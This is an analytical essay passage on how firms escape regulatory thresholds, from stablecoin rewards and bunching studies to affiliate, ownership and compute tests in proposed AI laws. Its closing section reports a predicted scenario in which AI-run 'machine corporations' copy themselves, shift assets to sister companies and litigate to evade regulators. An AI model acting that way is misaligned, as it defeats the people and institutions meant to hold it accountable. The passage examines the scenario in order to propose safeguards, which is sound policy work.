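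The ban names issuers but not exchanges, the companies through which most people buy and hold stablecoins. *What Is a Stablecoin Reward* (Daodu, 2026) traces how interest on reserves reaches customers through Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, and Coinbase, an exchange.

Suppose a customer keeps $10,000 in stablecoins on an exchange and the reserves behind them earn 4%, or $400 a year. The issuer would break the law by paying the customer $300 of that. If it instead pays the exchange $350 under a contract to promote the stablecoin, and the exchange pays the customer a $300 "reward", the customer receives the same amount. An exchange might also tie the reward to some other activity, such as making a purchase, and base a further argument on the word "solely".

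This is a gap in the definition, but Coinbase did not change its form to exploit it, since it was already paying rewards on USDC before Congress wrote the ban. The crypto industry argues that Congress deliberately allowed companies other than the issuer to make such payments, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *OCC Proposes Stablecoin Issuer Regulation, Finalizes Rule on National Trust Banks Authority* (2026) explains. The argument has some force, because legislators knew about these rewards and could have mentioned exchanges. Banks answer that a ban with such an obvious way around it achieves very little.

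In February 2026 the OCC proposed a middle course. It would have presumed a violation if an issuer had an arrangement to pay an affiliate or related company that in turn had an arrangement to pay holders for keeping the stablecoin. The issuer could have tried to prove otherwise. The OCC would have judged other arrangements case by case, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), a bank trade publication.

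The final rule of 21 October 2026 left out the proposed limits on exchanges' rewards, according to EconoTimes' *OCC Rule Drops Proposed Limits on Stablecoin Rewards, Drawing ABA Criticism* (2026). Radar Digital's *OCC finalizes GENIUS Act rules for stablecoins in the US* (2026) reports that regulators will look at each programme individually; the rule did not declare all rewards lawful. The American Bankers Association objected within hours. Another bill, the CLARITY Act, would have capped the rewards, but the Senate failed to advance it on 15 September, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026).

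Both the act and the OCC's rule take effect on 18 January 2027, so the ban's effects are not yet known. If exchanges continue to pay rewards, the risk that worried the banks will remain, because a depositor choosing between a bank account and a stablecoin cares about the return, not which company pays it. The rest of the act may still make stablecoins safer. The OCC's rule also sets standards for reserves, redemption and risk management, as *OCC Finalizes Rule to Implement GENIUS Act on Payment Stablecoins* (2026) explains, and an issuer can't avoid those by sending money through an exchange.

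### Measuring how firms respond to thresholds

Individual cases show how firms can avoid regulation, but not how many do. To find out, economists look at how firms are distributed by size. Without a threshold, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases. If a duty begins at fifty employees and some firms stay small to avoid it, there will be more firms than expected just below fifty and fewer just above, a pattern economists call bunching.

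#### French firms at fifty employees

A French firm takes on many duties when it reaches fifty employees. From 1995 to 2007, these included setting up a works council and a health and safety committee, sharing profits with staff, and following a special procedure for large layoffs. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, measures how firms responded, using data on all French firms from that period.

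They found a clear excess of firms just below fifty. They then built an economic model in which better-managed firms grow larger, and estimated that the duties would have to cost the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour to produce the distribution in the data. They put the total cost to the economy at 3.4% of GDP if wages adjust only partly, and 1.3% if wages can fall freely.

The gap between the last two figures shows how much the total depends on the model. The bunching is a direct observation, but the national cost depends on assumptions about wages and how the firms would otherwise have developed. The calculation also leaves out most of the benefits of the duties, such as safer workplaces, so it can't show whether France set the threshold in the wrong place.

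Some firms that appeared to stay below fifty employees may have done so only on paper. In a 2010 article in *Économie et Statistique*, Nila Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier compared two official sources and found that the excess of firms below fifty was much larger in the figures firms gave on their tax returns than in payroll records, which list individual workers. For example, a firm with 52 people on its payroll might have reported 49 to the tax office.

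That could be dishonest, but an honest firm could also get different totals under different methods, because the law counted part-time and temporary staff in its own way. Either way, such a firm had not turned down work or dismissed anyone to stay below the threshold. A study that relied on tax returns alone would therefore overstate how much the rule held firms back and understate how many escaped it.

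#### Japanese firms that split

When Japan introduced a value-added tax in 1989, it let firms with annual sales of up to 500 million yen use a simplified method. An ordinary firm paid 3% of the value it added, roughly its sales minus its purchases. Most firms using the simplified method could assume their value added was only 20% of sales, whatever the true figure.

A firm with sales of 900 million yen, whose actual value added is 40% of sales, or 360 million, owes 10.8 million yen in tax under the ordinary method. If it splits into two companies with sales of 450 million each, with the same people doing the same work, both can use the simplified method. Together they then owe 3% of 180 million, or 5.4 million yen, which is half as much.

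Kazuki Onji tested for this in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds* (2009) by comparing the sizes of Japanese corporations before and after the tax began. After 1989, corporations clustered just below 500 million yen. Onji attributes this to larger firms separately incorporating parts of their business to pass for several small ones. The before-and-after comparison makes an older cause unlikely. However, the cluster could also include firms that held back or understated their sales, so the cluster alone does not show how many firms split.

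Splitting differs from the false headcounts in France because the new companies really exist and the tax office can find them in the company register. It also differs from staying small because the business as a whole has not shrunk. A rule that adds affiliates together would stop splitting. Japan instead lowered the threshold in stages, to 50 million yen by 2004, so far fewer businesses could qualify.

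#### American banks near $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act imposed extra duties on banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and stricter ones above $50 billion. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (2023), by Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao, uses these thresholds to estimate what the rules cost. It compares the actual distribution of bank sizes with the one its model predicts without the rules, and infers the cost from the difference.

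Banks bunched below the thresholds. This implied that the rules' costs were substantial, but much lower than banks had reported. The bunching is better evidence of those costs than the banks' complaints, because a bank gives up real business to stay below $10 billion but loses nothing by exaggerating.

Bunching can't show how a bank kept its assets down. The bank may have made fewer loans, in which case some borrowers went elsewhere or went without. Or it may have sold loans shortly before its reporting date and bought similar ones afterwards, so that it was smaller only briefly. Regulators can discourage such temporary sales by using a bank's average assets over several quarters.

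### How far the comparison holds for AI developers

The statistical methods won't work on developers of the most advanced models. Bunching below a threshold is visible only among hundreds or thousands of firms, and only a handful of developers have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. If three developers stopped just short of that figure, that could easily be a coincidence. The methods are more promising for AI laws that cover ordinary employers. California's privacy rules on automated decisions, for instance, have a revenue threshold, but the same threshold triggers the state's other privacy duties, so any bunching would be hard to attribute to the rules on automated decisions.

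Because there are few AI developers, regulators can also look at each reorganization separately, as the oversight council did with Zions. In the swaps case, a specialist data firm noticed that trades were missing because banks had to report trades to a central database. AI training has no such database, so a developer that transferred a half-trained model to a sister company would leave no public trace.

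AI developers also don't need a charter or any other permission to start. A bank needs a licence to take deposits and insurance to keep them, which gave Congress a firm basis for regulation in 1987. Training compute comes closest to a feature that an AI developer can't give up, since nobody has trained a frontier model from scratch without a great deal of it. But distillation already lets a company obtain some of the same abilities with much less, so compute may turn out to be something a developer can give up, as a bank can give up a loan portfolio.

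A financial firm that leaves one regulated category usually enters another. Zions kept the OCC as a supervisor, industrial loan companies have state and federal supervisors, and the London swap affiliates answer to British regulators as well as to the Federal Reserve. This remaining oversight is one reason it is hard to show that leaving did damage. A developer that falls outside an AI law may have no other supervisor for the same risk, so the experience of finance may make avoidance look safer than it would be for AI.

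The GE Capital case is the hardest to repeat. The council could tell that GE Capital had become less dangerous because the council had years of detailed accounts and an agreed idea of what made a lender fragile. AI regulators have neither a long record nor a settled measure of how dangerous a developer is. For example, under the revenue tests in the state frontier laws, a developer whose sales fell below the threshold would move to the lighter tier the following year with the same models. To leave the category as GE Capital did, a developer would have to show what its models can no longer do, or who can no longer use them, and no state yet requires that.

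## Legal tools that close the gaps, and their costs

Financial regulators often responded to restructuring with rules that apply regardless of a firm's organizational form, such as the consolidation test for swaps. AI legislators can use similar tools, and some recent bills do. The tools block different ways of avoiding the rules, and most also burden organizations that never tried to avoid them.

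### Adding up the companies in a group

The usual remedy for a business that divides itself is to add its affiliates' figures together, as the state frontier laws do with revenue. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would add up spending too. It would treat any entity that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations as a frontier developer. It has two higher tiers, based on totals for the preceding 36 months.

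| Tier | Gross revenue, with affiliates | Spending on AI development, with affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A developer must reach both figures to enter a tier. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. Licensed organizations would also assess how well very large developers manage catastrophic risk. The bill deliberately excludes smaller firms. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that it covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models".

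These tests would suit some developers better than the state laws do. The start-up that raised $3 billion would count as large once it had spent $1 billion and earned more than $50 million within three years. A university with a big hospital would count as large only if it also spent $1 billion on AI. A newly spun-off laboratory could count as large within months, because the test is repeated on the first of every month. But a laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier indefinitely if it had no affiliate with revenue.

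The July text also differs from the state laws in how it defines affiliates. The state laws cover direct or indirect control, while the bill covers an entity that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". A literal reading includes a subsidiary held through a holding company but excludes one the parent owns directly, so a group could shed an affiliate by simplifying its structure. A court would probably resist that result, and the drafters could prevent it by adding the word "directly". Like the state laws, the bill leaves "control" undefined. It also has no equivalent of New York's "group of persons acting in concert" for unrelated firms that train a model together.

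Congress has not passed the bill, and Trahan has already revised it. Precise definitions would matter even more in two stricter proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A developer that fell outside either proposal's definitions would avoid that proposal's requirements.

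### Ownership and headquarters

A law can avoid arguments about control by setting a fixed percentage of ownership. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that exporters may not supply with certain goods without a licence. The list used to apply only to the organizations it named, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year*). On 29 September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed ones (Cleary Gottlieb, *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists*, 2025).

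The rule adds together the stakes of several listed owners and follows ownership down a chain. If a listed company owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third, the restrictions apply to the third, even though the listed company's economic share of it is only a quarter. The restrictions do not automatically apply to a company in which a listed company holds 49%, even if the listed company chooses the whole board.

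This rule was in force for six weeks. The United States suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as a result of trade talks with China, so the suspension is not evidence that the rule had failed. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027. Until then, the list again covers only the named organizations and any parts of them that are not legally distinct, such as branches, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025).

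The main burden falls on exporters, who have to find out who owns their customers. Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* notes that this was hard for businesses without ready access to ownership data. A similar ownership test in an AI law would be easier to meet, because a developer would usually have to identify only its own owners. It would also include some investors that have no influence, such as a pension fund with 60% of a laboratory's shares but no votes. A control test would probably exclude that fund.

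A newer export rule depends on where a group has its headquarters. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a licence requirement has applied since 19 November 2026 to advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting around export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. A Chinese group could not escape the rule by having a Singapore subsidiary rent chips in Malaysia. It might try to move its headquarters instead, but that is a much larger step than registering a subsidiary.

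### Clauses against circumvention

Some laws forbid companies from arranging their business to escape them. The EU's Digital Markets Act places special duties on very large online platforms, which it calls "gatekeepers". It presumes a company is a gatekeeper if the company passes financial thresholds and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Under Article 13(1), a company may not "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to get around these thresholds. If it does, the European Commission can still designate it as a gatekeeper. Article 13(2) lets the Commission demand information when it suspects such a practice.

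Article 13(4) applies to companies that are already gatekeepers. It forbids any behaviour, whether contractual, commercial or technical, that undermines effective compliance. The Commission only has to show that the behaviour has this effect, whereas under Article 13(1) it must show a purpose.

Apple and the Commission have already disagreed about how to count a service under the Digital Markets Act. In 2023 Apple argued that Safari was three separate browsers, for phones, tablets and computers, and that only the phone version met the thresholds. The Commission decided that Safari was a single browser because people used it for the same purpose on every device. That definition settled the matter, so the Commission did not have to prove what Apple had intended.

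The EU AI Act has no general clause of this kind. One modelled on Article 13(1) could forbid a group to divide the training of a model to stay below a compute threshold. It would cover the sister company that adds just under a third of the original compute under a common plan. The Commission would need evidence of that purpose, such as internal messages or a transfer that made no commercial sense. A clause based on effect would be easier to enforce but would also cover a firm that innocently built on a model someone else had published.

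EU law already has a general principle against abuse. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a German company exported potato starch to Switzerland, collected an EU export subsidy, and immediately brought the starch back. The Court of Justice held that a company loses such an advantage if the arrangement formally complies with the rules but defeats their purpose, and the company intended to obtain the advantage by artificially creating the conditions for it.

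The principle might help against a Toronto employee who signs her name under an AI system's rankings. It is less suited to fines, because the Court stressed that repaying the subsidy was not a penalty, and a penalty would have needed a clear and unambiguous legal basis. An explicit clause in the AI Act would provide that basis and warn companies in advance.

### Making affiliates pay

In veil piercing, a court disregards the separation between a company and its owners or affiliates. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), an article on legal personality and AI, notes that courts can do this when somebody uses a company to commit fraud or injustice. They do it sparingly, since limited liability would mean little if creditors could routinely collect from shareholders.

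The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed, would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities in some cases. Affiliated companies would have become jointly and severally liable, which means that the state could have collected the full amount from any of them. A court had to find two things:

- in developing their corporate structure, the affiliates "took steps to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability";
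- because of those steps, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages, or an injunction.

For instance, a technology group might put a model that cost $150 million in computing power into a subsidiary with $1 million in assets. If a violation damaged property, the maximum penalty for a first offence was 10% of the computing cost, or $15 million. The subsidiary could pay only $1 million of that. The state could have recovered the other $14 million from the group if it proved that the group had set up the subsidiary to avoid liability and had acted unreasonably in doing so. If the group had put the model there years earlier for tax reasons, the state probably could not have proved an intent to avoid liability, even though the shortfall would have been the same.

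The clause concerned who would pay for a violation, and it would not have imposed duties on a company outside the definition of a developer. It therefore helps when a covered subsidiary lacks the assets to pay, but does little about a group that arranges its affairs so that no member is covered.

This distinction also weakens Ball and Ramakrishnan's answer to the worry that a developer might split its spending between companies. They point to four existing doctrines: veil piercing, the consolidation of related companies in bankruptcy, the "integrated enterprise" test in labour law, and common control tests in banking. The first two mostly determine whose property creditors can reach. The other two are closer to what an AI law needs, because they can determine whether a statute covers a business.

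Courts disagree about the labour test. Some federal courts count the employees of closely integrated companies together when deciding whether an employer is large enough for discrimination law to apply. In *Papa v. Katy Industries* (1999), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that belonging to a large, integrated group was not enough reason to count a small employer's workers with the rest of the group's. It allowed exceptions, including one for a business that had split itself up to escape the law. Under that approach, a regulator would again have to prove why a developer had split itself up.

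State law can also make veil piercing harder. Louisiana courts could once disregard the separation between affiliates because of signs of common control, many of them lawful and ordinary. A 2024 law limits courts to grounds that would also justify holding a human owner liable, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 277 (SB 10)* (2024). A legislature that wants an AI law to cover whole corporate groups should say so in the law, since judge-made doctrines vary between states and can change.

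### Designation and registration

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Bullock and colleagues explain that the Commission considers seven criteria, including the model's size, training data, capability test results and number of users. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision if it has new and detailed reasons.

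Designation is the best tool for dealing with distilled models and models whose makers stopped training just below the compute threshold, because the Commission doesn't have to prove intent to avoid the Act. But it settles only the model's status, not who its provider is. Developers also can't predict a designation as easily as they can count compute, and a company with enough at stake may challenge the decision in court, as MetLife did.

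Registration can reveal a developer that has wrongly decided a law does not cover it, but not if only covered developers have to register, as in New York. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, took a better approach to high-risk systems. Under Article 49(2), a provider had to register a system whose use was on the high-risk list even if it considered the system exempt. The public could then see the claim of exemption, and an authority could check it.

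A developer has less control over information that comes from a third party. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer that used enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and keep some records for seven years in case the Attorney General asked for them. Those records could have revealed a training run whose developer had never registered. A customer might have avoided the check by renting half of the computing power from each of two operators, so the rule would have worked better if the state had combined their records. The rule would also have given the state commercially sensitive information about customers that had done nothing wrong.

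The table matches these tools to the routes they close.

| Route | Tool | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing revenue or spending among subsidiaries | Adding up affiliates | A split into companies with no common controller |
| Dividing a training run by agreement | Anti-circumvention clause, or a definition that covers persons acting in concert | Firms that extend each other's published models without any contact |
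| Buying through a foreign subsidiary | Ownership or headquarters test | A 49% stake; a group that moves its headquarters |
| Leaving penalties with an empty subsidiary | Veil piercing | A subsidiary set up earlier for ordinary reasons |
| Training a capable model with little compute | Designation | Copies that people downloaded before the decision |
| Deciding privately that a law does not apply | Registration with a low threshold | A developer that files nothing and uses its own chips |

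None of these tools helps much with a model that a developer keeps in-house outside the EU. A legislature would have to change the law's territorial scope to cover one.

### Regulating the developer or the model

The need for these tools depends partly on what triggers a law. Ball and Ramakrishnan want laws on frontier AI to apply to organizations, such as those that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI, writing in their own names, prefer a threshold based on a model's training compute. They would combine it with other measures and update it regularly (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025).

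The best argument for regulating organizations is that much of the danger does not come from any single model. A developer might fail to guard an algorithm that could let a foreign government build powerful models, or hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems. It might also have a highly capable model that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker one that has it, which together are more dangerous than either alone. A law that imposes duties only on particular models could miss all of these risks.

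Compute is also becoming harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen if a covered model discovers a more efficient design and its developer uses that design to train a second model below the threshold. A spending test would still cover the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, as an example of what compute tests miss. It outperformed many frontier models at coding, but California's proposed threshold almost certainly would not have covered it.

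They acknowledge that an entity-based law could cover too little if dangerous abilities spread to many firms behind the frontier. Lawmakers could lower the spending threshold, but the law would then include companies that spend heavily on harmless systems. They say they have no very good answer for the remaining risks.

Arnold and Bernardo argue that the special problems of foundation models come from the models themselves, not from who made them. Training compute tracks those problems fairly well, since at any given level of computing power in use, a model trained with more compute tends to perform better. Developers can usually tell whether a compute threshold covers them, because models differ in compute by orders of magnitude. Arnold and Bernardo consider compute hard to manipulate, but warn that a threshold can become useless once a few companies show how to get around it.

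The main objection to their position is based on distillation, which they call a "meaningful obstacle". They suggest that rules meant to prevent particular harms may have to cover distilled and derivative models, though one set of paperwork could cover several similar models. They would also use tests of a model's capabilities alongside compute to determine coverage. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if coverage depended on dangerous capabilities, developers would have a reason not to look for them. This objection is weaker if compute remains the first filter, because developers above the compute threshold would have to run the tests anyway.

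An invented developer, Rowan, illustrates how a split affects the two triggers. Rowan spends $1.2 billion a year on research and trains one model with 1.6×10^26 operations. The last column assumes a compute test that counts all the training behind a model, including training by other firms.

| What Rowan does | $1 billion spending test | Same test, with affiliates | Compute above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
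| Divides its spending equally between two subsidiaries, one of which trains the whole model | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Has each subsidiary do half of the training | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Becomes two independent companies that still share the training by contract | Not covered | Not covered, unless one controls the other | Covered |
| Becomes two independent companies that each train a separate model with 0.8×10^26 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

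The compute test does better in the third row because splitting a company does not reduce the compute used to train its model. But California's version of the test also depends on how much compute each person has used, so it would cover neither half in the second or third row. In the last row, nobody has made the larger model, so the split has changed the activity as well as the company's structure.

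Corporate changes that remove common control can therefore take a developer outside a spending test with an affiliate clause, and technical changes that reduce the compute needed for training can take it outside a compute test. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could combine the two approaches. A single model trained with more than 10^26 operations could trigger duties that cover the developer's whole business, including its security and its smaller models. They call this a sensible intermediate step, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. A law could also cover any developer that met either test, but it would then regulate more firms.

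Borio and colleagues' analysis of finance offers a way to choose the duties. An entity-based rule is right when safety depends on the combination of a firm's activities, and an activity-based rule is enough when limiting one activity would be sufficient. A bank's loans and deposits can each be sound, but the bank may still fail because depositors can withdraw their money before borrowers repay. By the same reasoning, the developer with two complementary models needs rules for its whole business, while the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot can apply to any company that runs one.

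### What the tools require of investors and regulators

A broad test of control could make investors hesitate to fund a laboratory. A fund that can veto the laboratory's budget may not know whether its other companies' revenue counts toward the laboratory's total. The laboratory may not know either, and may need information that the fund does not want to share. Legislators could exempt investors that have neither votes nor special contractual rights, or let a laboratory ask for a binding ruling before it accepts the money. Arnold and Bernardo recommend exemption processes of this kind, in which a regulator, an outside certifier or the company itself could decide.

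Universities need a narrow exception. Exempting them by name would let a company avoid the rules by placing a commercial model in a joint institute. New York prevents this for most institutions by exempting only their academic research. The FRONTIER Act's spending test would exempt nearly all universities without naming them.

Updating thresholds is harder. Arnold and Bernardo regard it as perhaps the most important part of an AI law, since a fixed threshold may soon cover harmless models, miss dangerous ones, or do both. They would limit the regulator's discretion with scheduled reviews and a statement of the law's purpose. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has both, with a review at least every two years, but it lets the regulator only raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. If more efficient training made a model trained with 5×10^25 operations as dangerous as today's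 largest, Congress would have to lower the compute threshold itself.

A regulator cannot always make up for a narrow statute. Bullock and colleagues explain that an agency's definition can clarify a statutory one but generally cannot override it. They add that recent changes in American administrative law make rapid updates to definitions harder to defend. For example, courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The Federal Reserve lost its case over nonbank banks even before those changes.

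The regulator also needs staff. Under the FRONTIER Act, the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days from enactment to set minimum standards for safety frameworks, create a licensing system for the organizations that assess them, and define a substantial modification of a model. The forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for doing little to set up the office that would do this work. A weak office could apply a simple compute threshold more easily than a test of control or purpose, which would require officials to study contracts and motives.

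Copying the state laws into federal law would keep their gaps. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would codify laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois and then override the states. Developers would have one set of rules to follow, but if Congress copied the undefined term "control" and the revenue test unchanged, no state could try a better definition.

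### Companies that copy themselves

All of these tools assume that a person or parent company stands behind a corporate structure. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes an argument by Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute about what would happen if AI ran companies. Hoel and Aguirre call such companies "machine corporations", or M-corps, and expect them to have ordinary corporate rights but no manager whom a court could imprison.

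In their scenario, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the EU. When a regulator pursues one, the group files court challenges, moves the assets it can reach to sister companies, and sets up new companies to hold them. This is a prediction, but legislators are considering laws that could make such schemes easier. A draft bill in Delaware would let AI agents manage companies, and President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed a category of non-human corporation in June 2026.

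A fine deters an M-corp less if it can move its assets before the regulator collects. Suppose breaking a rule earns an M-corp $5 million, the fine is $30 million, and the chance of being caught is 20%. The expected fine is $6 million, which is more than the M-corp would gain. If the M-corp can move all but $1 million out of reach, the expected loss falls to $200,000. Raising the fine would not help, because the regulator could still collect only $1 million. A human manager in the same position would also have to consider the risk of prison.

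Adding up affiliates would work if one person controlled all the copies of an M-corp. If the copies owned one another in a circle and each followed the same software, there might be no controller, and veil piercing might lead only from one empty company to the next. New York's phrase "persons acting in concert" fits better, since companies count as persons and the copies would be carrying out one plan, but the state would still have to find their assets. At least four American states prohibit legal personhood for AI, but those laws would offer little protection because an M-corp would be an ordinary company run by software.

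Hoel and Aguirre propose requiring every company formed or doing business in a jurisdiction to have an identifiable person who really controls it and answers for its conduct. They also want a national registry that links each AI agent to a human supervisor, and rules that could cut M-corps off from banks. Requiring a responsible person is the most useful of these measures because it would apply before any harm occurred. They have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as that person, or how far one country could restrict companies formed in another.

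The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have argued that some legal rights for AI could make humans safer. *From Slaves to Synths?* disagrees, warning that a corporate shield for AI could protect "engineers and developers who program autonomy into systems and then disclaim control".

California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, already limits that defence. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend against a claim for harm by arguing that the system acted on its own. An injured person could therefore sue the developer of the software behind an M-corp without first working out who owned the company. The claimant would still have to prove the rest of the case, and the developer would have to be subject to a California court's jurisdiction.
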